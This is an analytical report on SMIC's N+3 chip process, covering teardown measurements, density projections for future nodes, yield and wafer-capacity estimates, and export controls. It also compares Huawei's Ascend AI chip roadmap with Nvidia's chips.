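N+3 arrived in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Observers' guesses had ranged from an improved N+2 to a true 5 nm process. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported meaningful density gains over N+2 but found the process "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes. Patel and colleagues had correctly forecast the date in 2023 but overestimated the density, at more than 130 MTr/mm².

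N+4 had still not appeared in autumn 2026. Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks two dies, and the compute die is still made on N+3, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

TechInsights sells its measurements to subscribers, so the best public figures come from a competitor, SemiAnalysis, which opened a teardown laboratory in June 2026 and chose the Kirin 9030 for its first public report. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe how the team cut thin slices from the chip's logic and memory areas and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. They cut in two directions because the wires in successive layers run at right angles, and each direction shows only every second layer.

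For comparison, they did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 and N+3 are both improved versions of a 7 nm process, but TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted.

Logic density depends largely on gate pitch and cell height. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of equal height. The gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, determines a cell's width, and the row determines its height. The smaller the product of gate pitch and cell height, the more transistors fit in a square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from two common cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a circuit that stores one bit at 40%.

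| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Wire pitch, lowest layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire pitch, M1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Wire pitch, M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire pitch, M3 | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Logic density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The N+2 density is calculated from its gate pitch and cell height, assuming its cells otherwise resemble those of N+3. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% higher density comes from its shorter cells.

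SMIC shortened the cells by redesigning the circuits and the process together. Modern transistors carry their current through fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. Early versions used three or four fins per transistor. N+3 and the dense version of N6 use two, which saves height but weakens the current. N+3 also saves height by placing the gate's electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, whereas N6 places it off to the side. Both processes save width by isolating neighbouring cells with a single narrow break instead of a double one, although this makes the cells affect each other's electrical behaviour more.

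To reach its density, SMIC needs SAQP for the lowest wiring layer, while M1 and M2 can just be made with SADP. None of the lower wiring layers on TSMC's N6 needs more than double patterning. SMIC's finest wires alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of unevenness that SAQP produces, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. SMIC's fins are taller relative to their width than TSMC's, with a ratio of 9.5 compared with 7.8 on N6, which gives the gate better control of the current. Ahmad and Wagner caution that these measurements come from a handful of slices and are approximate.

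The density gain carried over to the finished chip. A cell on N+3 nominally takes up 18% less area than on N+2. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized processor cores, whose design hardly changed from the previous model, shrank by about 22%, partly because of better layout. Huawei used the space to add another core, more graphics units and larger caches while keeping the die nearly the same size.

On-chip memory improved too. The memory cell in the team's slices was an unusual eight-transistor type, so they estimated the size of the standard six-transistor cell at 0.026 square micrometres, slightly smaller than in TSMC's 7 nm and 6 nm processes. TSMC's cell shrank to 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm and did not shrink further at N3E, so SMIC trails N3E by only about 1.24-fold in the density of these cells, compared with 1.9-fold in logic. The slowdown at the frontier has therefore already helped SMIC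 with AI chips, which contain a lot of on-chip memory.

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis compete for customers, and their findings agree. N+3 is 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which has a density of about 138 MTr/mm². Later measurements show that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5% from N+2 to N+3. Tom's Hardware's earlier article *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* had wrongly inferred from the wording of the TechInsights report that the gate pitch had barely changed and that SMIC was mostly shrinking the wiring.

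### A tighter wire pitch than Intel's

SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, Intel's newest process, even though SMIC's wires are closer together than those in Panther Lake, Intel's first laptop processor on 18A. SMIC's wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Panther Lake. The pitch comparison made headlines, including *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026).

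Wire pitch in the lowest layer is a poor measure of a process because that layer only connects transistors inside a cell. Signals travel between cells on the layers above, and if those are too crowded, designers cannot use all the density that the transistors allow. On most chips, power wires take up space that signal wires could use. Intel moved the power wires to the back of the silicon in 18A, which left more room at the front, so it could use a looser pitch. The process allows a pitch as tight as 32 nm, but Intel built Panther Lake largely from taller cells designed for speed, which do not need wires that close together.

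SMIC needs the tight 32.5 nm pitch because it has no backside power and is fitting five wires between the power lines of a very short cell. Patterning wires this close together is an achievement, but it also adds a cost that Intel avoided.

### Density without efficiency

The Kirin 9030 uses far more energy than its rivals for the same work. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's small efficiency core delivers 20% more performance on integer arithmetic from 1 watt. That makes Apple's core 5.4 times as efficient. The gap reflects both Apple's much newer process and its better designs.

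Comparing Huawei's chip with an older Apple chip roughly separates the effects of design and manufacturing process. Apple's M1 from 2020, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process, also draws about 4.5 watts per fast core and is 57% faster than Huawei's. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design. The rest of its lead comes from a clock speed about 16% higher at the same power (1.57 / 1.35). The 16% understates what TSMC's process contributed, because a core that does more per cycle also tends to use more energy per cycle, and a denser process leaves more room for such a core.

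Running the same core on two processes is a better test. In 2023, Patel and colleagues did this with a small core that Huawei and Qualcomm had both licensed from the British designer Arm. The core performed about as well on SMIC's N+2 as on Samsung's 4 nm class process, at about the same power. This is a good result for N+2, though Patel and colleagues attributed part of it to Samsung's poor yield.

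N+3 matches N6 in density, but no comparable test shows whether it also does in power, because Ahmad and Wagner compared only the structures of the two processes. They report that from N+2 to N+3, the smallest cores became 45% more efficient on integer work, while the mid-sized cores became 7% less efficient on integer work and 16% more efficient on floating-point work. Neither type of core could hold its rated top speed, which suggests a limit in heat, power or stability.

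SMIC's customers also seem to have fewer transistor options than TSMC's. On N6, TSMC offers three-fin cells for the parts of a chip that need speed and two-fin cells for the rest. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin's logic, even in its fastest core. They suggest that SMIC's small customer base and China's limited design software explain this.

The weaknesses of Huawei's phone cores matter little for its AI chips, which consist mostly of arithmetic units, but the power each transistor uses is very important. Matching the density of a 2020 TSMC process would not be enough to match what TSMC's customers get today.

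### What N+4 and N+5 would take

SMIC has published no plans for its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner projected them from the dimensions of N+3, asking which ones SMIC could still reduce. Their N+4 would need these changes:

1. SMIC removes one of the five wires that run between a cell's power lines, which lowers the cell from 228 to 198 nm.
2. It halves the isolating gap between the two kinds of transistor in each cell, so that they still fit. Intel and TSMC have both done this on processes that use EUV.
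3. It tightens the M2 wires from 40 to about 35 nm, so that enough of them still pass over the shorter cell. M2 then needs SAQP.
4. It reduces the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel managed without EUV.
5. It either tightens M1 to 36 nm, which probably requires SAQP there too, or relaxes it to 54 nm and makes the cells harder to wire.

The projected density follows from the two cell dimensions: 113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) = 137.8 MTr/mm², the same as TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but the combination would make N+4 harder than N+3 was, and they expect it to take longer and cost more.

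| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (MTr/mm²) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 | measured |
| N+4 | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 | projection |
| N+5 | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 | projection |

N+5 would depend on moving the power wires and some transistor contacts to the back of the silicon, as Intel has begun to do. This would free space at the front, so the cells could shrink to 170 nm even as the pitch of the lowest wires widened slightly to about 34 nm. SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, then align patterns and expose contacts from the back. The gate pitch would hardly change, and even with EUV the industry has not gone below 48 nm in practice. Beyond N+5, Ahmad and Wagner expect ordinary shrinking to become so unattractive that Huawei will rely more on stacking logic vertically.

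TSMC states that its N2P process is 1.2 times as dense as N3E, which would give it a density of about 259 MTr/mm². That is 2.3 times the density of SMIC's N+3 and would be 1.9 times that of N+4. TSMC plans to increase density at least another 1.2-fold with A14 in 2028. If N+4 reached mass production only then, the gap would be back at 2.3-fold. The slowdown at the frontier will therefore narrow the gap in logic density only if SMIC has N+4 soon.

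### How far multi-patterning could go

Chen is more optimistic about DUV. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* describes his way to wire chips in two directions with three or four masks, aimed at the 2 nm node. He notes that SAQP can in principle quarter a 76 nm pitch to 19 nm. He also found a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 with a target pitch of 24 nm. A cell 6.5 of these pitches tall would measure 156 nm, within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm cells.

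Another patent, from the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier, describes a way to limit the number of masks. In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, Chen writes that it could produce wires at about a 28 nm pitch with three DUV masks if designers keep the cuts far enough apart. EUV also struggles to print this pitch in one exposure, so Chen concludes that three DUV masks could compete well with several EUV masks. In the title of one article, he raises the prospect of more than 300 MTr/mm² without EUV.

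These pitches are physically possible, but pitch alone does not determine density. With a 156 nm cell and the 54 nm gate pitch projected for N+4, the same calculation gives about 175 MTr/mm². A 48 nm gate pitch would raise that to only 197, and reaching 300 at that pitch would take cells about 100 nm tall. SMIC's patent application describes combining areas of fine SAQP lines with areas of looser lines, down to a 38 nm pitch, that designers can arrange more freely. Chen reads this as SMIC choosing flexibility over density.

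A patent is also weak evidence about yield. At a 24 nm pitch, the margin for an ideal cut falls from 8 nm to 6 nm, while the machines' overlay error stays the same. N+3 already has alternating wire widths at a 32.5 nm pitch. Chen has shown that 5 nm is not a hard limit for DUV, but this does not establish that a fab could sell chips with wires at a 24 nm pitch.

### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel's 10 nm process is the main precedent for trying to do too much with DUV. Intel planned to ship it in the second half of 2016 but postponed it in 2015 because of difficulties with multi-patterning, which required four, five or six exposures for some features. By early 2018, Intel was shipping only small volumes, and that April it moved volume production to 2019 (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*).

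Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told analysts that the 10 nm yield problems came from not having EUV and from "the amount of multi-patterning and the effects of that on defects", according to DVHardware. He also conceded that Intel "bit off a little too much" by aiming for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, as quoted in Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production*. Intel had these problems even though it was one of the world's most experienced chipmakers and could buy any DUV machine on the market.

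TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, so DUV alone does not explain Intel's failure. Intel tried to make a very large jump at once, while SMIC has moved in smaller steps. N+3 was about 22% denser than N+2, and the projected N+4 would be another 22% denser. Each step lets SMIC's engineers learn from a process that already works. Intel eventually fixed its process, and later versions have a gate pitch close to the one SMIC would need for N+4.

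But SMIC's small steps start much closer to the limits of DUV than Intel's large step did, and SMIC cannot buy the DUV machines with the most accurate alignment. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected significant yield problems already at N+3 because of its tight wiring. SMIC has made N+3 work well enough for an expensive phone, but AI chips for data centres are much larger, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would yield too few working dies of that size to be viable.

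## Yield, wafer cost and fab capacity

TechInsights' doubts about large N+3 dies concern yield. A fab spends the same amount on processing a wafer however many of its dies work, so lower yield raises the cost of each working die. It also reduces output, because SMIC can process only a limited number of advanced wafers a month.

### Why large dies fail more often

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies that escape is then

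Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend, give two useful sizes. Epoch AI puts the two logic dies of the Ascend 910C, from 2025, at about 665 mm² each and those of the 2026 model at about 400 mm², a reduction that it attributes mainly to yield. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 mm².

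A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, with the die's area A now in square millimetres, this is 70,686 / A − 942 / √(2A). SMIC does not publish prices for its advanced wafers, so the table uses an assumed price of $10,000, a little more than Thompson's figure for TSMC's 7 nm process. SMIC's extra patterning steps probably make its wafers more expensive, and a price of $20,000 would double every cost below.

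| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at D = 0.1 | Good dies | Cost per good die | Yield at D = 0.3 | Good dies | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone) | 459 | 87% | 400 | $25 | 66% | 304 | $33 |
| 400 mm² (AI) | 143 | 67% | 96 | $100 | 30% | 43 | $230 |
| 665 mm² (AI) | 80 | 51% | 41 | $240 | 14% | 11 | $920 |

Tripling the defect density adds about a third to the cost of a phone die but nearly quadruples the cost of a 665 mm² die. At the higher density, a wafer of phone dies contains about 42,000 mm² of working silicon, while a wafer of 665 mm² dies contains only about 7,000 mm². In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said SMIC was using relatively little of its capacity for Ascend dies because this difference made phone processors more profitable.

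The model somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies because defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die do no more harm than one. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering, Y = (1 + DA/2)^−2, gives a yield of 25% instead of 14% for the 665 mm² die at the higher defect density.

Designers can also save many defective dies. An AI die consists largely of identical computing units, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest as a slightly weaker chip. Suppose these units fill 70% of a 665 mm² die, and the defect density D is 0.3 per cm². The chance that no defect hits the other 30% of the die is 55%, and the chance that at most one hits the units is 59%. Multiplying the two gives 33% saleable dies, compared with 14% perfect ones. Tolerating a second defect in the units raises the saleable share to 46%. The designer can sell all the chips to the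 same specification, which means some lost performance on every chip, or sell a range of weaker models.

### Estimates of SMIC's yield

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates differ widely. *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, by the journalist LaPedus, quoted two analysts in June 2025. Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, citing supply-chain checks, put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60% to 70%, up from less than 40% in late 2023. He believed a "5.5 nm" process was still on a pilot line with yields below 20%. The consultant Sam Wang estimated yields for three Huawei chips, a phone processor and two AI chips of different sizes. His estimates ranged from 25% to 46% on a 7 nm class process and from 15% to 36% on a 5 nm class process.

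Later yield figures are no more reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of a roughly 20% yield for the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC's N+2 process. In March 2026, a Reuters report published by Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, cited analysts who called SMIC's yields weak but gave no number. ChoZan's market overview, *China AI Chips*, gives a 7 nm yield of 20% to 40% without naming a source or die size.

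Yield falls as dies get larger, so yield figures are hard to compare without knowing die size. TD Cowen's 60% to 70%, from a discussion of phone shipments, and Bloomberg's 20% for Cambricon's chips may describe the same process. If 70% of 137 mm² dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 per cm², and at that density a die of about 620 mm² would have a yield of 20%. Epoch AI uses the same starting point to calculate a yield of 12% for an 800 mm² die. The size of Cambricon's dies is not public, so the TD Cowen and Bloomberg figures are compatible but do not confirm each other.

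Wang's figures are harder to fit to the simple model. A drop in yield from 46% for the phone processor to 25% for the large AI die would mean that the AI die has only 1.8 times the area, but a 665 mm² die has almost five times the area of a Kirin 9020. Wang may have allowed for defect clustering or for losses that affect dies of every size, but the only explanation quoted is "with certain assumptions".

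In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If each contained one 137 mm² die, SMIC would have needed about 8,400 wafers a month at a 70% yield, or 12,800 at Wang's 46%. TD Cowen estimated in 2025 that Huawei was buying about 15,000 7 nm wafers a month, enough in either case. SMIC can clearly make phone dies in volume, but the shipments are consistent with either yield estimate.

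### How many advanced wafers China can make

Estimates of capacity differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Date | Coverage | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen | June 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | about 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
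| UBS | early 2026 | China, apparently 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, with a target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called their figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources also described a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. For comparison, TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

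Idle machines might explain some of the difference between SemiAnalysis's and Nikkei's figures, because an estimate based on tool purchases would count them before they are in use. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the new machines might not form production lines in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, which quotes Zhao, takes this as a reason to doubt the 100,000 target.

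The size and quality of the dies affect output even more than the disputed capacity. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month only for 400 mm² AI dies, at D = 0.3, it would get about 10 million good dies a year, enough for 5 million chips with two dies each. The same wafers would yield about 1.3 million chips with two 665 mm² dies each. Raising capacity from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month would multiply either chip count by 2.25. Switching from the larger die to the smaller one would multiply the number of chips by about four, though each chip would have 40% less silicon.

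In practice, AI chips compete for these wafers with phone chips and orders from many other customers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025 and thought a memory shortage would limit production instead. For other designers, wafers may well be the tighter limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design on China's effort to replace Nvidia. Huawei could also run short of wafers again. Epoch AI points out that Huawei would need more wafers from SMIC if it stretched its memory by attaching more logic to each gigabyte.

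### Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs

China is trying to spread advanced production beyond SMIC. Its second-largest foundry group, Hua Hong, is preparing a 7 nm process at the Shanghai plant of its subsidiary Huali (HLMC). Reuters' sources expected a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, Dawn reported. Huawei and SiCarrier, a toolmaker it backs, were helping to develop the process. Biren, an AI chip designer that had lost access to TSMC, was already using the line to prepare a prototype.

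Reuters could not find out how Hua Hong had acquired the technology, but Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. A licence saves Hua Hong years of development and makes sanctions that target only SMIC less effective.

Huawei is also building fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from practically nothing two years earlier. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the three fabs at full output could exceed the capacity that SMIC's comparable lines had at the time.

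These plans seem to be running late, or at least there is still little visible production. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm class foundry. New fabs could add a lot of capacity later, but the public evidence does not justify counting that capacity as current output.

Demand for the existing lines is also growing. On November 16, 2026, the United States tightened its rules for foreign foundries and packaging firms that work on advanced chips. Biren and two other Chinese designers, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, responded by stressing their domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. An analyst told Yicai that even firms with enough orders might have to reconsider how much manufacturing capacity they could get and when.

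### Imported machines, parts and repairs

SMIC's expansion has relied on foreign tools that the controls did not cover in time. The United States usually announces new restrictions before Japan and the Netherlands adopt their own. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese firms use this gap, often about six months, to rush through years' worth of orders. ASML could still sell China its older NXT:1980 DUV machines, which can make 7 nm chips. Chinese toolmakers can also buy some critical parts, such as vacuum chambers and valves, from countries without matching controls.

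Hua Hong's 7 nm plan shows how quickly the supply of chipmaking tools can become uncertain. In April 2026, after the Reuters report, the Commerce Department told three large American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants, the Huali plant and another that was probably still under construction. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) explains that the department sent letters to individual companies, which take effect without the usual lengthy rulemaking. Hua Hong may be able to buy substitutes from Chinese or other foreign suppliers, so the letters could delay the plant without stopping it.

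A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would go further. It would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions and cut off repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese fabs. The bill was still a draft in late November 2026, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

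A fab can stockpile machines to protect itself against a ban on sales, but a ban on servicing could still hurt it because the machines need spare parts and adjustment. If Chinese engineers could not maintain them alone, existing capacity would shrink. A machine that drifted out of alignment could also lower yield well before it broke down.

### Whether subsidies make the cost irrelevant

Harjani's argument that a government with enough at stake will pay for inefficient production looks stronger for AI chips than it did for phones. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, which has two 400 mm² logic dies. At a defect density of 0.3 per cm², the two dies would cost about $460 if wafers cost $10,000 each. Even if SMIC charged twice as much per wafer, the dies would account for less than 5% of the chip's price. Memory, packaging and testing add to the cost,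 but a poor logic yield alone would not make such a chip unaffordable.

The Chinese state has money to cover any losses. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, with SMIC as a main beneficiary, according to Enki AI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*. SMIC is profitable overall. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its net profit rose 123.4% from a year earlier. Controls that keep foreign competitors out have helped it raise prices.

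Those profits do not show that 7 nm production pays for itself. SMIC's total capacity is 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to TrendForce, or about 490,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers. Even SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month for 2026 is about an eighth of that capacity. Zhao attributed the strong third quarter partly to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, most of which do not need an advanced process. Profits from older nodes could be supporting the newer ones without any visible subsidy.

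A subsidy can cover the cost of a ruined wafer, but the machine time spent on it is still lost. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that one DUV machine can complete about 2,000 wafers a month if each needs 60 exposures. At that rate, a denser process needing 80 exposures would reduce output to about 1,500. Patel and colleagues write that the NXT:1980 can probably go beyond 7 nm if throughput and yield "can be ignored or subsidized". That may be possible for a small supply of chips for the military or an expensive phone, but a country trying to maximise its computing output with a limited number of machines needs both to be high.

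A denser process could reduce a fab's total output of working transistors. On Wang's figures, the yield of a large AI die falls from 25% to 15% between the 7 nm and 5 nm classes, so a wafer contains 40% fewer good dies of the same size. Density would have to rise by 67% to keep the number of working transistors per wafer constant. The projected N+4 would be only 48% denser than N+2, and it would need more exposures. Wang's figures are too uncertain for a forecast, but they show why SMIC might sensibly keep making many AI chips on an older process after a newer one becomes available.

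Spending can still add machines over time, through stockpiling, higher payments to suppliers and investment in Chinese toolmakers. But a production line needs every type of tool, so one missing type can leave the others idle, as with Zhao's equipment.

Better engineering can raise output without new machines, and large dies benefit most. The Mate 60 Pro's processor measured 107 mm², so TD Cowen's figure of less than 40% for its yield at launch implies a defect density (D) above 0.86 per cm². A yield of 60% to 70% on the later 137 mm² processor implies a D between 0.26 and 0.37. For a 400 mm² AI die, that improvement would have raised the yield from about 3% to between 22% and 35%. SMIC took almost two years to make the improvement, and further progress at this rate would add more AI dies than most of the planned fabs would.

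Experienced process engineers are scarce, and Hua Hong and Huawei need them for their new plants while SMIC needs them for its N+3 and N+4 processes. Hua Hong gets SMIC's recipe under a licence, but its staff still have to find the sources of defects on their own line. If that line started with SMIC's 2023 defect density, about five of the 143 AI dies (400 mm² each) on a wafer would work.

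## Larger packages and larger clusters in place of better transistors

Huawei does not expect SMIC's transistors to catch up soon. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated a point from the year before when he told the company's annual conference that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" (*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025). He said Huawei would therefore build its computing power from the nodes it could get. It does this by putting more silicon into each package and connecting more packages into one machine.

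### Huawei's current and planned AI chips

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one piece at a time (decode). Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every piece. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. The two chips use the same logic dies but different memory.

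In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next two chips, the Ascend 960DT and 960PR. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the 960DT's new date is three quarters earlier than the original target. The 970 and 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029, according to *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника* (Jin, 2026).

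The table combines these dates with Xu's specifications and Epoch AI's analysis of the dies and processes. The memory figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and those for the 970 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Computing rates are in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Process | Logic dies | Computing rate (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Date |
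|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 7 nm class, many dies from TSMC | 2 × 665 mm² | 0.78 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2025 |
| 950PR | SMIC N+3 | 2 × 400 mm² | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | early 2026 |
| 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 2 × 400 mm² | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | late 2026 |
| 960DT (planned) | SMIC N+3 | unknown | 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit), by the 2025 plan | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | early 2027 |
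| 960PR (planned) | SMIC N+3 | unknown | about 8 (4-bit) | unknown | unknown | third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 (planned) | probably SMIC N+4 | unknown | 4 (8-bit), 8 (4-bit), by the 2025 plan | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 2028 |

The figure for the 960PR is an inference. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the chip's 4-bit rate was double what observers had expected, and Xu had promised 4 PFLOPS for the 960 a year earlier. Huawei's planned cluster of these chips also supports this figure, since *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives it 120,000 PFLOPS from 15,488 chips, or 7.7 PFLOPS each. The 960DT may not get the same boost, because Huawei is reportedly favouring bandwidth over raw computing power in that version (*Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, Violante, 2026).

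The 950 scores lower than the 910C on one common measure, H100-equivalents, at 0.51 against 0.79. Epoch AI calculates these figures by comparing a chip's on-paper performance with that of one Nvidia H100, using 8-bit rates where the chip supports them and 16-bit rates otherwise. The 950's smaller dies give it 40% less logic silicon than the 910C, and its performance per square millimetre is only about 6% higher. Huawei used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program, including support for the style of code that Nvidia's GPUs run.

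### Where the gap to Nvidia's B300 comes from

Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, 6.75 times as much as the 950. Larger dies explain a factor of roughly 2. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 mm² in one exposure, and the B300 has two dies close to that limit, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm².

Density explains much less, since the B300's 5 nm class process is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3.

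Another part of the gap comes from how the chips handle short numbers. At 8 bits, the B300 does about 4.5 PFLOPS and the 950 does 1. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the B300's speed but only doubles the 950's, which adds a factor of 1.5 to the gap. Multiplied by the two earlier factors, this explains a factor of about 3.7 and leaves another 1.8 unexplained.

| Source of the gap | Factor | Does it depend on SMIC's process? |
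|---|---|---|
| More logic area | about 2 | indirectly, through yield |
| Denser transistors | 1.2 | yes |
| Faster 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 | hardly |
| Clock speed, power, matrix units and layout | about 1.8 | partly |

The last row can be checked against Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Its single die measures 814 mm², almost exactly the combined area of the 950's two dies, and is also made on a 5 nm class TSMC process. It does 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits, twice the 950's rate. Transistor density again accounts for a factor of 1.2, which leaves a factor of 1.6. So Nvidia gets roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as much arithmetic out of each transistor as Huawei does on a comparable process.

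Xu gave no clock speed or power for the 950, so this remainder is hard to divide further. Among the phone chips, Apple's M1 reached a clock speed about 16% higher than Huawei's Kirin at the same power. If TSMC's 5 nm process gives AI chips a similar advantage, the node would account for a factor of about 1.4 in all (1.2 × 1.16). Even if the whole remainder came from the node, the node would account for a factor of only 2.2 out of the 6.75.

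Transistor density therefore accounts for a minor part of the 2026 gap, but SMIC's process also holds Huawei back through its lower yields. If SMIC's yields matched TSMC's, Huawei could double the logic area without better transistors. Density will also matter more from now on, because Nvidia is moving from the 5 nm class to N3P for its next generation, Rubin, which raises Nvidia's density advantage from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2.

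### More silicon in each package

Xu planned for the 970 to reach 8 PFLOPS at 4 bits in 2028, four times as much as the 950. Moving from N+3 to N+4 should raise density by only about 20%, so other improvements have to supply the remaining factor of 4 / 1.2, or about 3.3. If all of that came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic instead of 800 mm². That is almost seven dies of the present size, or four as large as the 910C's.

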